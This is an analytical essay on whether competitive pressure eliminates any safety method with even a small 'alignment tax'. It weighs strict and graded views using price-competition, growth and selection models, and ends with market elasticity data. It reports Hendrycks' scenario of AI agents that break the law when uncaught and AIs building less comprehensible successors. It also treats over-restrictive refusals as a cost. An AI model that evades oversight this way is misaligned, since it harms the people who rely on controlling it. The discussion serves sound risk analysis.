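# Does any alignment tax lose under competition? The argument and its critics

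## What is an alignment tax, and what does the argument say about it?

AI alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it intend. An alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but one runs a safety check on every answer, which adds 1% to the cost of each query. Customers get the same answers from both. If both firms sell at cost, a customer who cares only about price has a small reason to pick the firm without the check, and the other firm must drop the check or lose the customer. This case could be taken to show that competition will eliminate every safety method that costs anything, or only that expensive methods are at risk. People who write about AI risk often conflate the two conclusions, although the first needs much stronger assumptions.

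An alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up to get an aligned system. *Alignment Tax*, the reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, counts extra developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money, and gives "safety tax" as another name. With no tax, the entry explains, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, and the only choice left is between an unaligned system and no system. The entry says the real tax probably lies somewhere between these extremes. A zero tax does look hard to reach for some methods. For example, requiring a person to approve each decision makes a process slower and more expensive.

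Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry gives the term's first recorded use as a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and says he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used the term for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is as competent as possible, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". His *AI alignment landscape* introduces the talk as an account of how this kind of alignment fits into the larger project of "making AI go well". He saw two ways to deal with the tax: companies and governments can find the will to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing to accept it anyway.

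Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) would take much longer to build, because it needs extra code and testing and because its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and the other cuts every possible corner. He proposed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more time, or two more years, whichever is less.

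### Three kinds of tax, and a way to measure one of them

A two-year delay is hard to compare with a 1% surcharge. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, sorted the costs of alignment into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw trained model into one aligned well enough to release.

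Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. During that training, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in recovered most, but not all, of the loss. Leike's rough guess for the development tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. He thought most of this cost would stay the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so its share of the total would shrink with scale, although he also expected bigger models to justify bigger alignment teams. The time-to-deployment tax was about nine months for GPT-3 and fell to about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because developers will need new supervision methods once models do work that people struggle to judge, and the old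 pipeline will not help much.

He proposed extra computation as a common unit for the performance tax. Suppose an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores lower, at Z′. The aligned model can often make up the difference by doing more work per question, for instance by writing several answers and keeping the best. If it needs T% more computation to score Z, the alignment tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers where the unaligned model writes one uses twice the computation, a tax of 100%.

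Leike's second example was a model that must write four answers on 10% of its tasks. He put the tax at 40%, but a reader pointed out that this is wrong. The other 90% of tasks still take one answer each, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, a tax of 30%. In general, a model that writes n answers on a fraction p of its tasks and one answer on the rest has a tax of p × (n − 1). The 1% safety check therefore imposes the same tax as writing a second answer to one question in every hundred.

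The conversion works only where more computation recovers the lost performance. If a model always refuses a legitimate request, no value of T closes the gap, because every extra sample is another refusal. Leike counted such refusals as performance taxes too. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses, and the rival systems Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which launched with fewer restrictions, found more users. Leike noted that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in several other ways.

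How much a tax matters also depends on what the system is for. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research rather than compete for customers. Suppose the computation for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well accept. The same tax on a product for sale would make it eleven times as expensive to run as a rival's.

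Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), by asking what it takes for one system to compete with another. He separated performance-competitiveness (how well the system does the relevant tasks), cost-competitiveness (how cheap it is to build and run) and date-competitiveness (how soon it can exist). In his view, competitions differ in which of these they reward. If the first project past some threshold gains a decisive advantage, a system twice as capable and half as expensive still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In an economy that fills up with AI systems over several decades, the date hardly matters compared with performance and cost. The same safety method can therefore make a project lose one kind of competition but do little harm to its chances in another.

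### Any cost, or only a large one?

One might draw either a strict or a graded conclusion from the 1% case. Let t be the size of the tax, and let p(t) be the chance that developers keep using a safety method with that tax when they compete without coordination. The strict claim is that p(t) is zero for every t above zero, because developers either abandon the method or lose their place to rivals who have. The graded claim is that p(t) falls gradually as t rises from zero. On the graded view, a method with a small tax may stay in use, but one with a large tax probably will not unless something forces every developer to bear the tax.

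This matters in practice to anyone who works on safety. An engineer who cuts a safety method's alignment tax from 20% to 1% has achieved a great deal on the graded view but nothing on the strict view, because a method with a 1% tax still loses. On the strict view, the only useful moves are to remove the tax entirely or to change the terms of the competition.

*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, is the clearest defence of the strict claim. The writer argues that safety is inherently unprofitable, that the most reckless companies will outperform the most responsible, and that ethical developers therefore "lose to unethical ones in the free market". In an exchange with readers on LessWrong, the writer went further and called alignment "structurally impossible under competitive pressure". On this account, any system that does not optimise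 as hard as possible will be outcompeted, so competition will eliminate alignment. The writer argues that rivalry between states or ideologies would produce the same result, but that capitalism produces it faster.

Readers replied that the argument was not new. One quoted a 2011 text that already described the race to build AI as a collective action problem, in which everyone bears the danger of an accident while the winner gets the benefit of being first. The writer answered that such texts only call alignment difficult, whereas the claim here is that competition makes it impossible. That is a fair reading of the 2011 passage, which describes a problem only "insofar as tradeoffs between speed and safety existed". Another reader asked why companies would knowingly join a race that kills them. The writer replied that they would not do so knowingly, because each safety shortcut improves a company's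 position in the short run and the outcome can follow without anyone intending it.

The essay behind this exchange supports the strict claim less than its conclusion suggests. Its premise is that responsible development needs "massive safeguards that reduce performance", and it warns that a company which puts safety first "too aggressively" will fall behind. In its scenario of developers giving up control step by step, one temptation is a 20% performance gain. These are all examples of a large tax. *Driven to Extinction*, a book that reuses much of the essay, refers to "extensive safeguards" and states that competition "guarantees that caution is a liability". Neither text argues that a 1% tax would be enough to make a developer lose. That would depend on how buyers choose, how many rivals there are and how much profit each firm has to spare.

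Better-known defenders of the strict claim are hard to find. The writers who might seem to qualify are discussing large taxes or extreme conditions. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn* forecasts that, by default, careful groups will fail to make the world safe before careless ones race ahead and destroy it. But the forecast assumes that alignment adds significant development time, and the remedy is a careful group with more than a year's lead, so the tax in question is large. Kokotajlo comes closer to the strict claim. He asks whether aligned systems must lose to unaligned ones in an extremely competitive economy, given that at least one unaligned system will cut ethical corners that the aligned ones won't. He points out that, with enough time, many designs will appear, and even minor differences in cost and performance can outweigh luck. But he adds that if cutting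 those corners brings only small gains, the worry applies only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense.

The graded claim has the stronger advocates, and Christiano gives the fullest version. He wants alignment methods to be secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method holds up even when someone is trying to break it. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying systems grow more powerful. A competitive method would ideally produce an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. He remarks that avoiding an unsafe AI is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one has to sacrifice.

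Christiano would count a method as competitive if the share of resources that goes to alignment shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful, even if the tax never reaches zero. Suppose a project with 10,000 units of resources uses 100 of them for alignment, and a later project with 1,000,000 units uses 1,000. The amount used for alignment has grown tenfold, but its share has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. Christiano would accept that pattern, though it could not satisfy someone who believed the strict claim that any tax loses under competition.

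He sets the bar this high for two reasons. First, it is fairly easy to see that a method is uncompetitive but very hard to say by how much, so a researcher who settles for a method that is probably efficient enough is likely to be too optimistic. Second, a developer cannot adopt an uncompetitive method alone. Without coordination, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this, but he considers it very difficult within one country and harder between countries, where a less cautious country may overtake one that restrains its own industry. He still expects that society will be able and willing to give up some efficiency for reliable alignment. The larger the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to accept it, and he wants researchers to make that problem as easy as they can.

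Leike takes a similar position but guesses that the trouble starts at a lower tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he wrote that companies in a highly competitive market cannot take on "significant" alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models accessed through an API, because customers can switch suppliers so easily. He also thought a monopolist would be reluctant to accept a tax, because it would have to sell a weaker product for less and would lose revenue with each day of delay, so competition adds to an existing reluctance.

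A third group doubts that the argument is strong when the tax is small. The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out this view in 2023, arguing against the strict claim that developers will refuse any method that carries a tax, or else lose to those who do refuse. He described this as a common argument, which suggests that it circulates more in conversation than in careful writing. Millidge had four objections. First, a developer can restrict some abilities without affecting others, and the restrictions are often what makes a system worth paying for. Second, some of the abilities that feature in stories of catastrophe, such as planning billions of years ahead, have no commercial value today, so developers lose almost nothing by giving them up. Third, the claim that small taxes are intolerable assumes an efficient market, while he expected the market for advanced AI to be very inefficient and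 controlled by a few large, rather conservative companies. Fourth, governments can impose the tax on every developer, as they already do with safety rules in other industries.

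## When would a cost of one per cent be fatal?

A rival that skips the 1% safety check is dangerous only if customers will leave over such a small difference in price, or if the rival can turn the saving into faster growth. The strict claim is at its strongest with six premises:

1. The products are homogeneous, meaning that buyers treat them as identical and only price decides the sale.
2. Buyers see every price and move to the lowest one at no cost.
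3. Each firm can serve the whole market.
4. Owners maximise profit, or owners who do so take their place.
5. No law or agreement binds every rival to use the safety method.
6. The safety method brings its user no offsetting gain, such as extra customers or fewer expensive failures.

Most of these are conditions for perfect competition. *Perfect Competition*, an essay by the blogger thezvi, lists the usual ones: many buyers and sellers, identical products and costs, free entry and exit, full knowledge of the market, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. If any of these is missing, the price no longer has to fall to the cost of making one more unit. The strict claim doesn't need many sellers, though. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued in 1883 that two are enough.

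### Price competition

Suppose two AI developers sell identical answers in batches. Only one runs a safety check, which raises its cost per batch from $1.00 to $1.01. If the safer firm charges $1.10, its rival can charge $1.09 and take every customer. The safer firm can respond with $1.08, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $1.01. The rival can then charge slightly less than $1.01 and still make a profit, but the safer firm would lose money by matching that price, so the rival makes every sale.

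As long as the tax is above zero, its size doesn't affect who wins. If the check added only a tenth of a cent, the cheaper firm would charge just under $1.001 and still take the whole market. With no tax, the two firms would split the customers equally. The safer firm's share therefore drops from half to nothing as soon as there is any tax, which is consistent with the strict claim.

However, the firm that drops the check gains little. It earns about a cent per batch, so if customers buy 100 million batches a year, it makes at most $1 million on about $101 million of revenue, and only while the other firm keeps the check. Once both firms have dropped it, both have costs of $1.00 per batch, the price falls to $1.00, and neither makes a profit. Neither made a profit when both used the check either, because the price then equalled their cost of $1.01, so customers end up with the whole saving.

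An owner who cared about safety could also accept a loss. The safer firm could charge $1.00, the lowest price its rival can afford, and keep half the customers while losing one cent on each of 50 million batches, or $500,000 a year. The premise that owners maximise profit rules this out. Without that premise, the safer firm survives for as long as someone will cover the loss, which is proportional to the tax.

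A deeper problem with using this model for AI is that neither firm can recover the cost of developing its product. If training an AI system cost $50 million, a firm making $1 million a year in profit would need fifty years to recover that. Investors who expected a market where one cent decides the outcome would not have paid for the second system.

Defenders of the strict claim can reply that investors sometimes guess wrong. *Perfect Competition* describes markets that become even harsher than the textbook case because too many firms pay to enter, expecting large profits later. The firms then can't break even and can't easily leave. The essay's examples are ride-sharing and, at times in the past, airlines. An AI developer that has already paid for training is in a similar position, since it will keep selling at any price above the cost of a batch. The Bertrand result could therefore hold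 for a while in an industry that nobody would have entered with full knowledge. The essay adds that such periods often end with a few large firms in control, which weakens competition again.

Even when products are identical, small cost gaps may matter less than the model predicts. Subhasish Dugar and colleagues found in a 2009 study of this kind of price competition that a small gap had relatively little effect. When the gap was large, the lower-cost firm undercut its rival and captured a large share of the market. This result fits the graded claim better than the strict one.

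### What if the cheaper firm cannot serve everyone?

The Bertrand result also depends on the cheaper firm being able to supply every customer. Suppose customers want 100 batches and would pay up to $1.50 for each, but each firm has only enough computers to produce 60. If the cheaper firm sells its 60 batches for just under $1.01 each, it makes a profit of about 60 cents. Customers can get the other 40 batches only from the safer firm, which can charge $1.50 for each and make a profit of 40 × $0.49 = $19.60.

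The cheaper firm then has a good reason to raise its price too. At $1.49 it would still sell all 60 batches and would make $29.40. The safer firm might then undercut it, and the price would start to fall again, but it would stop well above cost. Once the price falls to about $1.34, the safer firm makes more by selling 40 batches at $1.50 than by undercutting further. The cheaper firm can then raise its price again. Francis Edgeworth, an Irish economist, showed that prices in such a market may never settle.

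The safer firm can always make $19.60 by waiting for the leftover customers, and the cheaper firm could make $20.00 the same way. The safety check therefore costs the firm that uses it about 2% of its guaranteed profit. In the simple Bertrand model, that firm would lose every customer.

### Does it help if there are only a few firms?

Control of the market by a few large companies, which Millidge expects, is not enough by itself to protect small taxes, because in Bertrand's model two firms can compete away all the profit. But having few firms does help when the same ones compete repeatedly.

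Suppose both developers charge $1.20 and share the market. Either could undercut the other and roughly double its sales, but only until the other responded with a price war that wiped out nearly all the profit. Keeping the price up is worthwhile if each firm values next period's profit at least about half as much as this period's. With ten firms, a firm that undercuts the rest gains the customers of nine others, so the threshold rises to about 90%. Two firms can therefore keep prices high enough to cover a 1% tax more easily than ten can.

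A similar understanding could protect the safety method directly. Each developer would keep its safety check as long as it saw the other doing the same. This only works if they can observe each other's safety work and if skipping the check doesn't give one developer a lasting lead before the other can react.

### Fish farms, and when a selfish owner keeps the filter

Most people in AI safety first met this argument outside economists' models of price competition. *Meditations on Moloch* (Scott Alexander, 2014) gave it a much wider audience. The essay uses Moloch, the name of an ancient god, for the forces that push people into outcomes none of them wants. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner.

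A thousand farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1, so when they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's pollution, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they start to copy him. Once 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone used a filter, and the farms still using one earn $300. All but one of the owners then sign a pact to use filters. The one who stays out earns $999 a month, and the others gradually switch their filters off again to earn as much as he does.

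This example shows well how each owner can act sensibly and all of them end up poorer, but it gives less support to the strict claim. The filter is a large tax, at 30% of a farm's clean-water earnings. Steve also loses $1 a month through his own pollution, so he gains by switching the filter off only if it costs more than that. If it cost $10, or 1% of earnings, he would still come out $9 ahead. If it cost 50 cents, he would lose money by switching it off, so even a completely selfish owner would keep it running, and the tax would survive without any coordination.

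The minimum also depends on how many farms there are. If three farms produced the same total pollution, each farm's waste would cost its own owner about $333 a month, so a selfish owner would keep the $300 filter. With four farms, it would cost each owner $250, so a selfish owner would remove the filter.

The same calculation applies to an AI developer considering a shortcut. The developer saves the tax but takes on some extra risk of harm to itself. A. Nobody worries about an accident that kills everyone, which would harm the developer as much as anyone else. A developer that understood this would keep a safety method whenever the method cost less than the expected harm to the developer from dropping it. It would therefore drop a very cheap method only if it underestimated the danger or believed that its rivals would cause the accident anyway.

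Steve's neighbours can also afford to keep their filters for a long time. If filters cost $300, they still earn something until 700 farms have switched theirs off, and if filters cost $10, until 990 have. They follow Steve at first because they want his extra income, and only later because they need it to survive.

Alexander's sweatshop example is closer to the strict claim because the owner has no choice. *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, a set of slides about his essay, reproduces the passage. A garment maker with minimal profits might like to pay workers more, but this would raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. His rivals might all want to pay more too, but none of them can risk it without a guarantee that the others won't undercut them. Alexander concludes that under "sufficiently intense competition" companies must give up every value except profit.

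He generalises this into a rule. When people compete for one thing, someone eventually gets a chance to sacrifice another value for an advantage. Those who take the chance prosper and the rest die out, until everyone is back in about the same relative position but worse off in absolute terms. The process then repeats with the next value. If people can trade safety for profit, safety will disappear too, however little it costs.

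However, the rule applies only when competition is "sufficiently intense". In Alexander's examples of weaker competition, scientific journals fail to adopt more reliable methods and legislators fail to end handouts to companies. These are bad outcomes, but nobody has to give up everything to survive. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* also objects that the sweatshop case is true by definition, since a firm in perfect competition can do nothing but compete. Nintil also thinks Alexander's conclusions depend on people being completely selfish, and that they would look different if people were only 95% selfish.

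### Compound growth

Alexander also compares capitalism to evolution. Companies that customers want to buy from survive, grow and inspire imitators, and the others disappear. This suggests a second way to reach the strict conclusion, which only requires the cheaper firm to grow slightly faster than the safer one for long enough. It does not require identical products or customers who chase the lowest price.

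Suppose two firms start at the same size. The tax lowers the safer firm's growth rate by a fraction t, so it manages only 1 − t doublings each time its rival doubles once. After n doublings, the rival is 2^n times its original size and the safer firm is 2^((1 − t)n) times its own. Dividing the second by the first gives the safer firm's relative size:

relative size = 2^((1 − t)n) ÷ 2^n = 2^(−tn)

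If t stays above zero, the relative size goes to zero as n increases, so the strict claim is correct in the limit. But it falls to one half only when tn = 1, after 1/t doublings. For a 10% tax, that is ten doublings, during which the rival grows about a thousandfold. For a 1% tax, it is 100 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^30.

Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the safer one has a 1% tax on its growth rate. It would fall to half its rival's size only after the rival had doubled 100 times, which would take a century at one doubling a year. No company can grow that much. A rival with $1 billion of revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, after about 17 doublings. The safer firm would then still be 89% as large.

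The growth tax can be much larger than the cost tax, though. If firms grow by reinvesting their profits, the growth tax depends on how much of the profit on each unit, called the margin, the safety check uses up. The table below compares two firms that charge the same price and reinvest everything, one with unit costs of $1.00 and the other with unit costs of $1.01.

| Price per batch | Margin without the check | Margin with the check | Cut in growth rate | Rival's doublings until the safer firm is half its size | Rival's total growth by then |
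|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.02 | 2 cents | 1 cent | 50% | 2 | 4-fold |
| $1.10 | 10 cents | 9 cents | 10% | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| $1.20 | 20 cents | 19 cents | 5% | 20 | about a million-fold |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | 99 cents | 1% | 100 | about 10^30-fold |

The same one-cent check is a serious handicap in the first row but hardly matters in the last. The two arguments converge as the price falls towards $1.01, because the safer firm loses its margin and stops growing, as in the Bertrand model. A 1% cost is fatal when margins are about 1%, so a developer's margins are the first thing to check when judging whether it can afford a safety method.

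Luck makes small taxes matter even less. Kokotajlo suggested that minor differences in cost and performance can outweigh luck if there is enough time. That is right, but a small tax needs far more time than a large one. Suppose luck shifts the two firms' relative size by about 10%, in either direction, each time the rival doubles. These shifts partly cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of doublings, while the effect of the tax grows in proportion to the number of doublings. A 10% growth tax therefore outweighs luck after about two doublings and a 1% tax after about 200, so cutting the tax by a factor of ten makes the wait about a hundred times longer.

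### What if AI systems evolve much faster than companies?

The evolutionary argument looks stronger when the competitors are AI systems, because software can copy itself much faster than companies double. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour AI systems that behave selfishly, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

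Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three because different users will want different systems, developers will build new systems from old ones, and people will copy the more useful designs more often.

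In Hendrycks's main example, one company's AI agent must never break the law, while another company's agent must only avoid getting caught. The second agent might rarely break the law, but it has all of the first agent's options and some extra ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. If that is right, almost any restriction carries a tax above zero. He predicts that companies and countries that resist handing decisions to capable AIs "will simply be outcompeted". Even if some developers build AIs that care about people, he expects others to build less caring ones that spread further. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, gives the example of AIs that help build smarter successors that people find harder to understand.

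Hendrycks also has an answer to the problem of time. Evolution depends on how many generations pass, and he thinks many AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Nor is 10^30-fold growth necessary, because new copies can replace old ones without increasing the total number of systems.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for how traits spread, gives the speed of this process. Let s be the share of AI systems that use a safety method. Each safe system leaves w_S copies in the next generation, each unsafe one leaves w_U, and the average is w. If the copies are exact, the equation reduces to:

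change in s = s(1 − s)(w_S − w_U) ÷ w

Suppose half of all systems are safe, and an alignment tax means they leave 1% fewer copies than the others. After one generation, their share falls from 50% to about 49.75%. With a 10% tax, it falls to about 47.4%. The ratio of safe to unsafe systems halves in about 69 generations with the 1% tax and in about seven with the 10% tax. If a generation lasted a day, the 1% tax would halve the ratio in about ten weeks. Over a million generations, even a 0.0001% tax would be enough to halve it. Short generations are the best case for the strict claim, because even a tiny tax could then have a large effect in a short time.

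Whether a cost of one per cent is fatal depends on what counts as a generation. Each round of selection requires something to compare the systems and favour the cheaper ones, so a million copies of the same model are not a million rounds. Today's developers could make that comparison when they choose which model to build on, but not every few minutes. Hendrycks's fastest timescales apply to a later stage of his scenario, when AIs design other AIs and people have lost most of their influence over the process. His argument is therefore strongest if the most important safety failures have already happened.

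Hendrycks himself does not make the strict claim. He calls his story speculative and says that natural selection "may be a dominant force", and he thinks unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. His example of evolution outside biology also involves large differences. Internet Explorer lost its users after it became known as slow, unstable and insecure. Microsoft survived the loss by moving to Edge, a browser built on the same technology as its successful rival, Chrome.

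Nintil argues that markets differ from evolution because people can learn from each other and plan ahead, whereas evolution only keeps what has already worked. Learning from rivals could hurt or help safety, since a developer may learn that it can save money by dropping a safety check, or learn how to run the same check for less. The growth argument assumes that the tax never shrinks, but safety researchers are trying to reduce it.

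In Christiano's example of a competitive method, a project grows a hundredfold while the share of its resources that goes to alignment falls from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose this share is also the growth tax, and that it keeps falling tenfold with every hundredfold increase in size. When the tax varies, the total effect depends on the sum of the taxes over all of the rival's doublings. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so the sum is 6.6 × (1% + 0.1% + 0.01% + …), or about 7.4%. Although the tax never reaches zero, the safer project's relative size falls only towards a limit of 2^(−0.074), or about 95%.

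In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, thezvi finds the same confusion between a limit and a forecast in everyday pessimism about competition. Many people feel they must make any sacrifice that makes them more competitive, because otherwise someone else will make it and win. The essay argues that most of the world does not work this way. Coffee growers, for example, do not keep poisoning their customers to increase their yields, and most communities get most people to do their share. *Perfect Competition* traces the instinct to a thought experiment in which conditions never change, nobody coordinates, and whoever does slightly better keeps gaining ground. Real competitors face shocks that disrupt this process long before it finishes. The blogger still accepts that very advanced technology might make the pessimists right in the very long run, and explicitly excludes AGI from the reassurance.

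### What happens when each premise fails

The last row covers an assumption that only the growth argument needs.

| Premise | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The products are identical | Some customers prefer the safer firm's product and will pay a little more for it, so a small tax costs the firm only some of its sales. |
| Buyers see every price and move to the lowest | Customers stay if switching would cost them more than the 1% they would save. |
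| Each firm can serve the whole market | The safer firm sells to the customers its rival cannot serve, and prices can stay well above cost. |
| Owners maximise profit or lose their place to those who do | An owner can pay for the check out of profits or savings, at one cent per batch, for as long as the money lasts. |
| No law or agreement binds every rival | If a rule does bind them all, every firm has costs of $1.01, the price rises by a cent, and no firm gains by being less safe. |
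| The safety method brings no offsetting gain | If the check earns or saves its user more than a cent per batch, even a selfish firm will keep it. |
| The tax never shrinks | If the tax falls quickly enough as the firm grows, the safer firm ends up slightly smaller than its rival and stays there. |

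## Do customers leave a developer that costs slightly more?

In Bertrand's model, the more expensive of two firms loses every sale because buyers see no difference between the products. Leike's warning that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive rests on the idea that AI models are also nearly interchangeable. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he describes a market in which several companies have roughly equally capable models before any alignment work. If alignment makes one company's model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to a company with a similar but less aligned model.

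He cites DALL·E 2, which had fewer users than its less restricted rivals, but admits that this is only a correlation. Stable Diffusion, one of those rivals, was free to download and run, which would have attracted users whatever restrictions OpenAI had chosen. The restrictions also blocked some uses of DALL·E 2 entirely, so the case is a poor guide to whether customers would leave a product that does everything its rivals do but costs 1% more.

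### How many customers does a small price rise cost?

Economists often model this kind of choice with logit demand, in which each customer weighs the price against their reasons to prefer one product, such as how well it writes code or fits software they have already built. Customers with a clear favourite keep it after a small price rise, and only those who were nearly indifferent leave. The more alike the products are, the more customers are nearly indifferent.

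The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in a firm's sales when its price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of −3, a 1% price rise costs the firm about 3% of its sales. Suppose two firms split the market equally and every customer buys from one or the other. One firm raises its price by a fraction x while the other holds still. If ε is the size of the elasticity before the rise (3 in this example), the first firm's new share is:

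share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2εx))

For a 1% price rise at an elasticity of −3, the exponent is 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06, and the firm's share falls from 50% to about 48.5%. At an elasticity of −30, it falls to about 35%. As the products become identical, the elasticity grows without bound and the share falls to zero, so the strict claim is the limiting case of this formula. The firm would lose a large part of its share well before that limit, but its share falls to 1% only when the elasticity reaches about −230.

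The firm can instead keep its price and all its customers, pay for the safety check out of its margin, and earn less on each sale. When elasticity (ε) is lower, customers are more reluctant to leave, so the firm can charge more above cost. A firm maximises its short-run profit when its margin is 1/ε of its price. The table applies this rule to two firms with unit costs of $1.00, one of which then adds a one-cent safety check.

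| Price elasticity | Share after a 1% price rise | Share after a 10% price rise | Most profitable price before the check | Profit lost if the firm absorbs the one-cent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 48.5% | 35% | $1.50 | 2% |
| −10 | 45% | 12% | $1.11 | 9% |
| −30 | 35% | 0.2% | $1.03 | 29% |
| Identical products | 0% | 0% | $1.00 | There was no profit, and the firm now loses a cent on every sale |

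Passing the cent on to customers would cost the firm almost exactly as much as absorbing it, about 2% of its profit at an elasticity of −3 and 28% at −30. Either way, a small tax is a minor expense when customers have strong preferences but a serious one when their preferences are weak.

Leike's warning about a 10% tax is much easier to defend than the strict claim. If the price elasticity of demand is −3, a 10% price rise would drive away about three customers in ten, and if it is −10, three in four. So it matters roughly what the elasticity is for real AI models.

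### What if two companies sell exactly the same model?

Open-weight models offer a good test. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so any company with enough computers can host the models and sell access to them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied these hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. OpenRouter had listed 90 hosts by December 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

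Hosts charged widely varying prices for the same model weights. In the most extreme cases, the standard deviation of their prices was 1.7 times the average. If customers chose on price alone, any host charging more than the lowest price would sell nothing. Prices varied partly because hosts ran the models at different speeds. About 14% of hosts ran a model more than five times as fast as its slowest host did, and faster hosts tended to charge more.

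Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from 32,539 daily observations of each host's price and how many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) it served. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, and controlled for speed, delay and lasting differences between hosts. Their preferred estimate was −1.11, so a host that charged 1% more would serve about 1.1% fewer tokens. The statistical uncertainty runs from about −0.7 to −1.5. Even −1.5 is far from the −30 in the table, and further still from the strict claim's limit.

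But an elasticity of −1.11 is hard to believe as a long-run figure. By the margin rule, a host facing that elasticity would maximise profit by charging about ten times its unit cost, and a host with twenty rivals probably could not do that for long. The estimate relies on day-to-day variation, and a customer who ignores a price rise today may still leave next month. Demirer and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and could not completely separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

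Some of the measured price sensitivity may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, who can let the software pick a host using price as one factor. A host that charges more can lose the sale either way. If more buyers leave the choice to software that favors low prices, small price gaps could matter more than they do now.

### Do customers move between rival developers?

Hosts of open-weight models don't usually decide how a model is trained. That decision depends more on whether customers would switch from one developer's models to another's, and the evidence on this is weaker. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a supervised student paper, covers August 2025 to February 2026. Posted prices for individual models hardly changed in that time, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 broader products, such as all of one developer's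 flagship models. The average elasticity was −0.78.

That figure depends heavily on a guess about how many customers could have used OpenRouter's models but didn't. Lisk assumed the potential market was twice the usage on OpenRouter. At 1.5 times, the elasticity becomes −1.10. At three times, it becomes positive, meaning a product would sell more by charging more, and Lisk rejects that version. Averaging prices adds another problem because a product's average price falls when its users shift to a cheaper model within the same group, even if no posted price has changed.

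Lisk puts more weight on how customers substitute between products. The estimates imply that when one product's price rises by 1%, use of another product of the same type, open or closed, rises by about 0.13%, while use of a product of the other type rises by only 0.008%. A closed model's closest competitors are therefore other closed models, and a cheap open model may put less pressure on its price than the price gap suggests.

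An elasticity of −0.78 also implies that the developers could have raised their short-run profits by raising prices, because each 1% increase would have lost them less than 1% of sales. One explanation Lisk offers is that developers hold prices down to gain users who will later find it hard to leave. If so, developers expect customers to be less likely to switch in future.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its usage on OpenRouter grew almost exactly as much as usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. If customers had viewed the three companies' models as nearly identical, an improvement in one company's model should have drawn users from the other two as well.

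Some users also stay with old models after better ones appear, even though OpenRouter makes it easy to swap. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests several reasons. Testing a new model may be expensive, customers may have built their applications around a particular model, or the models may be good at different things. Any of these would help a developer whose model is slightly more expensive, but the first two would only help it keep customers it already has.

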